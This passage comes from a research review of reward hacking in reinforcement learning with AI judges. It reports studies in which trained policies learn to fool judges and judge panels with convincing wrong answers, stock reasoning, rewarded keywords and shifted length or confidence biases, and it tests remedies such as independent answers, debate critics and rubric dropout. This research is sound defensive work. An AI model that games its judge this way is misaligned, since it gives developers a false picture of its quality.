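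Mistakes in the gold labels matter most when the policy is usually right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts all of them along with 10 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. If the labellers mark 16 of the correct answers as wrong, the judge seems to have accepted 26 wrong answers out of 216, or 12%. A 2% labelling error rate on correct answers has more than doubled the measured false-positive rate. Rechecking the labels of just those 26 answers would catch these mistakes.

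How often to check depends on how quickly the system changes. In a simple model of gradual change, Zhang and Esposito show that the best interval between checks is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a check, $\kappa$ reflects the cost of acting on an outdated estimate, and $q$ is how fast uncertainty about the system grows. If a check costs four times as much, the developer should check half as often. They estimate that ratings of the interview agent became too old to be useful after about five weeks, although this figure is imprecise because the agent changed in a few sudden steps. Reward hacking can also spread suddenly. In five of the six CHERRL runs, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after the onset, so a developer who checked only every 200 steps could miss the start of the rise.

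## Do stronger judges, panels of judges or independent answers hold up better?

Using a stronger judge or combining several judges usually reduces the number of wrong answers that earn a reward, but models trained on their scores have still learned to write errors that fool large judges and whole panels. A judge that works out its own answer before grading is much harder to fool, but this only works for questions with one answer that software can match.

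### When a panel helps

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors that differ between them. Suppose the errors of each of $J$ judges have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the errors are unrelated, five judges cut the variance to a fifth. If the correlation is 0.5, five judges cut it only to 0.6 of its original size, and no number of judges can bring it below half. The panel is worth

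$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,\rho}$$

independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the errors of nine judges from seven model families were. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the gold label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer without gold labels would not know which judge was best.

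When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by reliability estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

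A panel also has to withstand a search for answers that it overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when a developer samples $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt, the panel overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

provided that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance $v$. With $\sigma = 1$, a correlation of 0.5 and 32 answers, the limit is 2.63 for one judge and 2.04 for five. With 1,000 answers, the limit for five judges is 2.88, so a wider search can cancel the benefit of the panel. The limit also assumes that the answers keep coming from the same distribution, which training changes.

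In a test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among a small model's 32 answers to each problem. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average. Four other, more elaborate rules, including one that used the lowest score from any judge, did not clearly beat the average. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not detect modest differences between rules.

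Researchers had already tried cautious ways of combining scores from several reward models. The methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) included using the lowest score and giving less weight to scores on which the reward models disagree, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Both methods make it harder for the model being trained to exploit one reward model's mistake, but neither helps when all the reward models make the same mistake.

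Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several of the reward models described earlier worked better than using one, and that it helped most when the models came from different pretraining runs. Even then, some reward hacking continued because all the models made similar errors.

### Why no voting rule rejects an error that convinces every judge

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers contain obvious errors and half contain convincing ones. Each of three judges accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the convincing ones, or 50% overall. If the judges' votes were unrelated across all wrong answers, all three would accept only 12.5% of them. But if their votes are unrelated only within each type of error, all three accept 0.1% of the obvious errors and 73% of the convincing ones, or 36.5% overall. If training then replaces the obvious errors with convincing ones, all three accept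 73% of wrong answers.

Zhou proves a more general result. Let $s$ be how convincing a wrong answer looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. The proof assumes that each $q_i$ rises, or at least never falls, as $s$ increases. It covers every rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, such as a majority vote or a unanimous one. As an answer becomes more convincing, each judge becomes more likely to accept it, so the panel does too. The rule must also accept when every judge does, since otherwise it would reject the correct answers that all the judges recognise. For three judges that vote independently at a given $s$, this means

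$$P(\text{panel accepts}) \ge q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s).$$

If an error is so convincing that each of the three judges will almost certainly accept it, the panel will almost certainly accept it too. This argument fails if one judge checks the answer in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing it is, for example by running a program.

Zhou tested whether such errors arise in practice by giving the answers from the self-judging experiment to other judges. The last column shows Youden's index, the share of correct answers a judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted.

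| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play | Youden's index, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36, 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

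These figures come from the random seed with the mildest result. Averaged over three seeds, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 44% to 65%. In the seed shown, the panel accepted almost as many wrong answers after self-play as Llama did alone. Independent votes would have brought the rate down to 47%.

Even when the reward was the panel's unanimous verdict, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not improve. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%, so the policy had learned errors that also convinced a judge outside the panel.

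*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged the judgments of four models, and training failed in a similar way. Late in training, the policy began producing stock reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the answer was wrong.

### Larger and more accurate judges

In Zhou's re-scoring, Qwen3-14B was the best single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones both before and after self-play, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong ones afterward. When Llama-3.1-8B, a judge from another model family, supplied the reward for the Qwen policy, the judge–truth gap after training was still about 40 points.

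A larger judge made a clear difference in Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on short Python problems, using another Qwen3 model as the judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. They measured the policy's true score by running the tests on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Best true score | Final true score |
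|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

With the smaller judge, the true score peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward rose. The experiment used one run per judge. Larger judges also helped in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. But when Liu and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges, the policies eventually got undeservedly high scores from the stronger reference judge too.

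A judge's accuracy before training seems to matter most when it is low. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than at the start, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate model raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

Few published controlled experiments use a frontier model as the training judge. Such a judge might make fewer errors that a small policy could find. But when a laboratory trains its strongest model, it may have no stronger judge available.

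### Giving a weaker judge a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The reward was the average of eight verdicts from the judge, but the model still learned to exploit it. The model's accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward rose.

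The researchers then had the same policy also act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge read both, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solution lost. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The judge also stayed accurate for much longer, so the policy kept most of its gain. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the policy reply to the criticism made up for this.

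Some of the extra stability may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, so the researchers had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words. These limits also prevented the critic from giving longer explanations that might have helped the judge.

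### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. When the judge was only told to solve the problem independently, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still visible, it accepted 1.2%. That test used 128 problems, about 90 of which the policy got wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one false acceptance. On the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

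A simple argument limits the false positives of such a judge. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must have made the same mistake. It can't do this more often than it makes mistakes of any kind, so

$$f \le 1-a,$$

where $f$ is the false-positive rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy on problems that the policy gets wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. The actual rate was lower because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. The judge that Zhou merely told to solve the problem accepted ten times as many wrong answers as the limit allows, so the policy's answer must have influenced it.

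The maximum possible false-positive rate can rise as the policy improves. Suppose the policy learns to give exactly the same answers as a judge that is right 93% of the time. The policy is then wrong on the same 7% of problems as the judge, and the judge accepts all of those errors. The false-positive rate is 100%, but the judge–truth gap is only 7 points, because the judge can reward a wrong answer only on problems it also gets wrong.

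Independent answers also worked as the training reward. In three runs with the Qwen policy, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers checked before and after training, while the usual judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers on the same problems. When Gemma-3-12B was the policy and a Qwen judge solved the problems itself, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed near 0.5%. Neither policy became clearly more accurate, but the Qwen policy had also gained only 3 points in similar short runs with the answer key.

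The judge had a large advantage in these tests because it could reason and the Qwen policy could not. Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. When Zhou repeated the earlier test of picking the best of 16 programs, answering first widened the gap between judge and truth from 59 to 64 points for the judge with 1.7 billion parameters, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 points for one with 8 billion.

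The method works better for sums and multiple-choice questions than for essays, because two good essays on the same question may make different arguments in different words. A judge that accepted only close matches to its own essay would reject good work, and one that looked for a general resemblance could reward essays for sounding like its own. The judge could instead commit to a list of facts or criteria before reading the essay, which Zhou leaves for future work. But a poor essay can satisfy an incomplete list, a problem Mahmoud and colleagues found with their medical rubrics.

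If some questions have known answers, the developer can give those answers to the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the late drop in accuracy. So few answers may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to "yes", so a confident rejection gave the policy a large negative reward.

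Some errors need much more frequent checking than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at intervals. Using it every ten steps was enough when the fault had only stalled learning. When the fault had destroyed the policy's accuracy, the perfect checker was needed every two steps, and even then the policy kept using the keyword that the faulty checker rewarded.

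### Calibrated judges

If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* doesn't write a verdict. It assigns a probability $p$ to the answer being correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell+b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Fitting the formula to 1,024 labelled answers gave $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, so a raw probability of 0.5 becomes a reward of 0.36.

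As described earlier, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy over 100 steps. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% with an answer key and 72.8% with random rewards.

Calibration alone probably doesn't explain why the policy failed to exploit the judge. Because $a$ is positive, calibration never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a wrong answer that outscored a correct one would still outscore it afterwards. The comparison judge, built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, was less well calibrated but also scored the policy below its true accuracy, by 9 to 13 points. Both judges were much larger than the policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

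The gap may also have stayed stable because the run was short. The policies that fooled Liu and colleagues' reference judge improved sharply only after 700 steps or more, so a stable gap over 100 steps is weak evidence about a longer run.

Checkable tasks also make calibration easier, because fitting $a$ and $b$ requires labelled answers. The same values of $a$ and $b$ worked less well on harder or different tasks. In a 50-step run on mathematics problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average reward of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. But the share of wrong answers that it considered correct stayed at 9% to 10%, and the policy showed no sign of exploiting the overconfidence. On programming problems, only 74% of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before the adjustment were correct. Calibrating an essay judge, which the study did not test,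 would require many careful human ratings.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

To measure how much random error training can tolerate, Plesner and colleagues took the real test results in their Python experiments and sometimes reversed them for a whole group of answers. Ignoring a small formatting penalty, a reversal changes the sign of every advantage $A$ in the group. If it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

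$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With 20% of groups reversed, 60% of the signal remains and points in the right direction. Late in training, the policy's average score was within 1 point of its score with accurate rewards at noise levels up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain, and the true effect at 20% could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

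Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. With 10% of answers reversed individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the same share of whole groups was reversed and 0.900 without noise. One likely reason is that reversing individual results can give correct answers to the same prompt different scores. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves their scores equal and has no effect. Reversing only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

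Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a prompt came up, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. This limitation matters for the unanimous panel in Zhou's experiment, which had a starting Youden's index of 0.31. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that if the panel's errors had been random, they would only have slowed learning. But the errors depended on what the policy wrote, so training could make them more common.

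A policy can also fail to learn an exploit because the judge rewards it inconsistently. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted a keyword only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it, because the keyword no longer gave enough of an advantage over answering normally.

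## Should the judge be retrained as the policy changes?

Retraining can help a judge keep up with a changing policy, as long as the new labels come from somewhere other than the judge. A judge can also learn from its own scores, but is then unlikely to correct mistakes it makes consistently.

### How judges age

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges trained on older models' answers could grade newer models' answers. The test used competition-style maths problems with known answers. The older models solved about 25% of the problems and the newer ones about 45%. Each judge compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and got credit only if it picked the right one whichever was shown first.

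The researchers fine-tuned three open models in three ways, on about 70,000 comparisons each. All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points even without fine-tuning, so newer answers may be harder to judge. A fairer test is to compare differently trained judges on the same newer answers, as the table does for judges trained with DPO.

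| Judge | No fine-tuning | Trained on older answers | Older answers, then newer | Newer answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Training a judge on newer answers from the start raised its accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Giving an old judge some extra training on newer answers recovered about half of that gain for Llama and almost none for the other two models. Singh and colleagues describe this continual training as a balanced way to adapt, but judging from their results, a short update may not be enough. The extra training lasted about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch. When the researchers let the 24-billion-parameter judge move further from its old version, its accuracy on newer answers fell to 62.4%.

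Judges trained on newer answers could still grade older ones, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on the older answers. Unfamiliar questions were a bigger problem. The DPO judges trained on newer answers were 3 to 9 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. A developer who tests a retrained judge only on the questions used to retrain it will therefore overestimate its accuracy on other questions.

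None of the models in this study had trained against the judges, so the results don't show how quickly a judge becomes unreliable when a policy is learning to exploit it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives some evidence on that. It trained policies against 4-billion-parameter judges, with and without fine-tuning, and rated the policies separately on the Elo scale used in chess. With judges that gave only an answer, fine-tuning the judge raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961. With judges that reasoned first, the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy whose judge had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a judge before the run therefore doesn't ensure that it will stay reliable throughout.

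### Updating the judge with outside labels

The most dependable way to update the judge is to train it on gold labels for the current policy's answers. The developer samples answers from the latest checkpoint, including many that the judge scored highly, because mistaken high scores do the most damage. The correct verdicts come from an answer key, tests or careful human graders. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the judge on these labels mixed with older ones, so that it keeps rejecting earlier exploits. Before switching to the new version, the developer compares it with the old one on labelled answers to prompts that neither has trained on.

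A retrained judge should replace the old one between training steps, so that the same version scores every answer in a group. Scores from before and after the switch aren't directly comparable, because the new version may be stricter or more lenient. Suppose the average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.60 at the first checkpoint after the switch. If the new judge scores the same set of the policy's answers 0.15 lower on average than the old one did, the policy has probably improved by about 0.05.

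Outside labels are easy to get for tasks that software can check. According to the Kimi website, Moonshot's K2 model judges its own work on tasks such as research reports. It receives outside labels throughout the run, but only for checkable tasks. Training on maths and programming results can help it detect a faulty calculation, but those results contain little information about whether a report is padded or flatters the reader.

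### Learning from the judge's own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a method called SAVE that updates a reward model without any outside labels. They add a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
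2. The software subtracts the predicted average from each score and discards answers that are too close to average. This filter loosens during the run until it keeps every answer.
3. The software labels the remaining answers as good if they scored above the predicted average and bad if they scored below it. It skips prompts with only one kind.
4. An update pushes the scores of good answers further above the predicted average and those of bad answers further below it. The software then refits the prediction.
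5. The updated reward model rescores the same answers, and the new scores train the policy.

With a 3-billion-parameter reward model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It reached 76.5% when the policy was frozen, so 0.8 points of the 1.3-point gain depended on the policy changing. Further training on an existing set of preferences gave 76.4%.

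Updating the reward model during the run also improved the policy, raising its win rate on Arena-Hard from 31.9% to 33.5%, while GRPO with the original reward model lowered it to 30.2%. A fresh policy trained with the finished reward model reached 33.9%. These results are encouraging, but GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and the adversarial policies of Liu and colleagues also scored well on Arena-Hard. The six accuracy benchmarks use fixed answers, so they don't show whether the reward model got better at judging the policy's later answers.

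The invented judge from earlier shows how such a method could go wrong. It gave correct answers 0.9, plain errors 0.2 and a rare kind of appealing error 1.0. At the start of training, the average score was 0.56, so SAVE would label correct answers good and plain errors bad, but it would also label the few appealing errors good. After strong optimisation, the average was 0.97. Correct answers scored below that, so SAVE would label them bad and the appealing errors good. Updating the judge on these labels would widen the gap in scores that the policy had exploited.

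Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training the policy produces harder examples for the reward model. One condition is that the reward model's loss responds to its errors, which is hard to ensure when the reward model supplies its own labels. The method is also sensitive to details. When the researchers used each group's actual average instead of a learned prediction, accuracy fell to about 69%, a drop much larger than SAVE's gain.

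### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated training on a model's own rewards can succeed even from a poor start. Their reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer:

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y).$$

In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, and a form of DPO moves it towards those it already considers more likely. After $T$ rounds, let $y^*$ be the model's most likely answer to a prompt. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the model gives $y^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

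$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+s^{-(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad s = 1+\sqrt{nc}.$$

- $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is large for a hesitant model.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of a top answer over the runner-up.

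Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks with every round. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. After a single round, the failure rate can still depend heavily on the starting model, and in the hardest cases it is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, that the penalty for changing the model is small enough, and that the model can represent the ideal result of the update. The assumption about $c$ is demanding for long answers because $c$ refers to the probability of a complete answer. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 90% at each of 500 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. The bound is then far above 1 for any realistic $n$, so it guarantees nothing.

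Even when the guarantee holds, it covers how confident the model becomes, not whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, and each round squares these probabilities and rescales them. The wrong answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. By the theorem's standard, the training has succeeded. The same process would help if the right answer had started at 60%, which may be why, as Fu and colleagues note, rewards of this kind have sometimes outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge that reads an answer and writes a verdict, as most AI judges do.

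### Rewriting the rubric during training

If a judge grades from a written rubric, a developer can update the rubric without changing the judge model. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reads the policy's answers, looks for a flaw in the rubric that may have encouraged bad behaviour, and recommends a change, such as a penalty for answers longer than the user requested. The system divides the rubric into an adaptive part, which it can revise, and an anchor part, whose wording never changes. Scores on the anchor part remain comparable across the run, but the policy can keep exploiting any weakness in it.

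*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds criteria one at a time. A frozen copy of the starting policy compares every pair of answers in a group on each criterion, and an answer's reward is its weighted share of wins. The newest criterion carries half of the weight, and the older ones split the rest equally. When a sixth criterion is added, the fifth's weight drops from 50% to 10%, so an exploit that works only on the fifth loses most of its value. The older criteria keep some weight so that the policy doesn't abandon them. If every comparison has a winner, the group's average reward is always 0.5, so the developer needs a separate test to measure progress.

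The quality of a new rubric depends on the information used to write it. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that rubrics written during training by a fairly weak model gave coding agents only weak guidance. The researchers instead had a stronger model write rubrics in advance by comparing attempts that software tests had already scored, so the judge could use them during training without running the tests. The method in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) revises rubrics as an agent improves and tells the judge not to guess whether the agent eventually succeeded. The judge must also quote the step that broke a criterion, which makes its verdict easier to check.

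Better instructions may still not be enough, as with the adversarial answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward at each step without rewriting the rubric. It leaves out a random share of the criteria and computes the reward for every answer in a group from the rest. The judge still applies the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

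Qwen3 policies of three sizes were trained on medical and science rubrics averaging almost 30 criteria per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' answers to separate benchmark questions as a reference judge. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table shows average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

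| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping some of the criteria, known as dropout, slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The largest science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from it. In the largest medical run, however, dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the score to 27.7%, slightly worse than with no dropout.

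The mathematics suggests why the protection is partial. Let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's verdict on that criterion and the group average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies the average advantage by $1-f$ and adds a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads by 1 point because of a single criterion, while another gains 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. Dropping half of the criteria at random adds a variance of 0.25 to the first answer's score and 0.025 to the second's. Learning to satisfy just one criterion therefore becomes noisier than learning to write a generally better answer. But training still pushes the policy towards the exploit on average, so the policy can eventually learn it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition,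 not an established explanation of their results.

Dropping criteria at random can be less effective when some are similar, because the ones that remain still reward the same behaviour. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes all three 50% of the time, and raised reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

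These results are tentative because nearly all of them come from single runs. In the one setting that was repeated, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 2.8-point gain from grouping similar criteria was measured against the weaker of those two runs.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

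If a judge favours long answers, the obvious correction is to subtract a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a reward model for 600 steps of GRPO. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each.

As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the damage wouldn't have shown up on that test alone. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

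A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers, both in standard deviations, with a correlation of $\rho$. If the judge adds $g_L$ points per unit of length and $g_C$ per unit of confidence, the optimum under a KL penalty of $\beta$ shifts average confidence by

$$\frac{g_C+\rho\,g_L}{\beta}.$$

Let $g_L = 1$, $g_C = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with $\rho = -0.5$, the two rewards' effects on confidence cancel. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.5. If length and confidence are unrelated in the starting policy's answers, removing that reward has no effect on confidence.

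Since $\rho$ depends on the policy, a test on a fixed set of other models' answers can't show what the correction will do. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a more general result by constructing four starting policies for which every score on the fixed test set is identical. The same correction succeeds without side effects for the first policy, succeeds with a side effect for the second, shifts training to a different bias for the third, and lowers quality for the fourth. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help to tell the four policies apart.

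The paper also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what GRPO compares, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original.

The same risk applies each time a developer retrains a judge or rewrites its rubric to remove a known fault. The paper recommends trying the corrected reward on at least two starting policies, either in a short training run or by picking the best of several answers. The developer should then measure correctness as well as changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections the paper reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.
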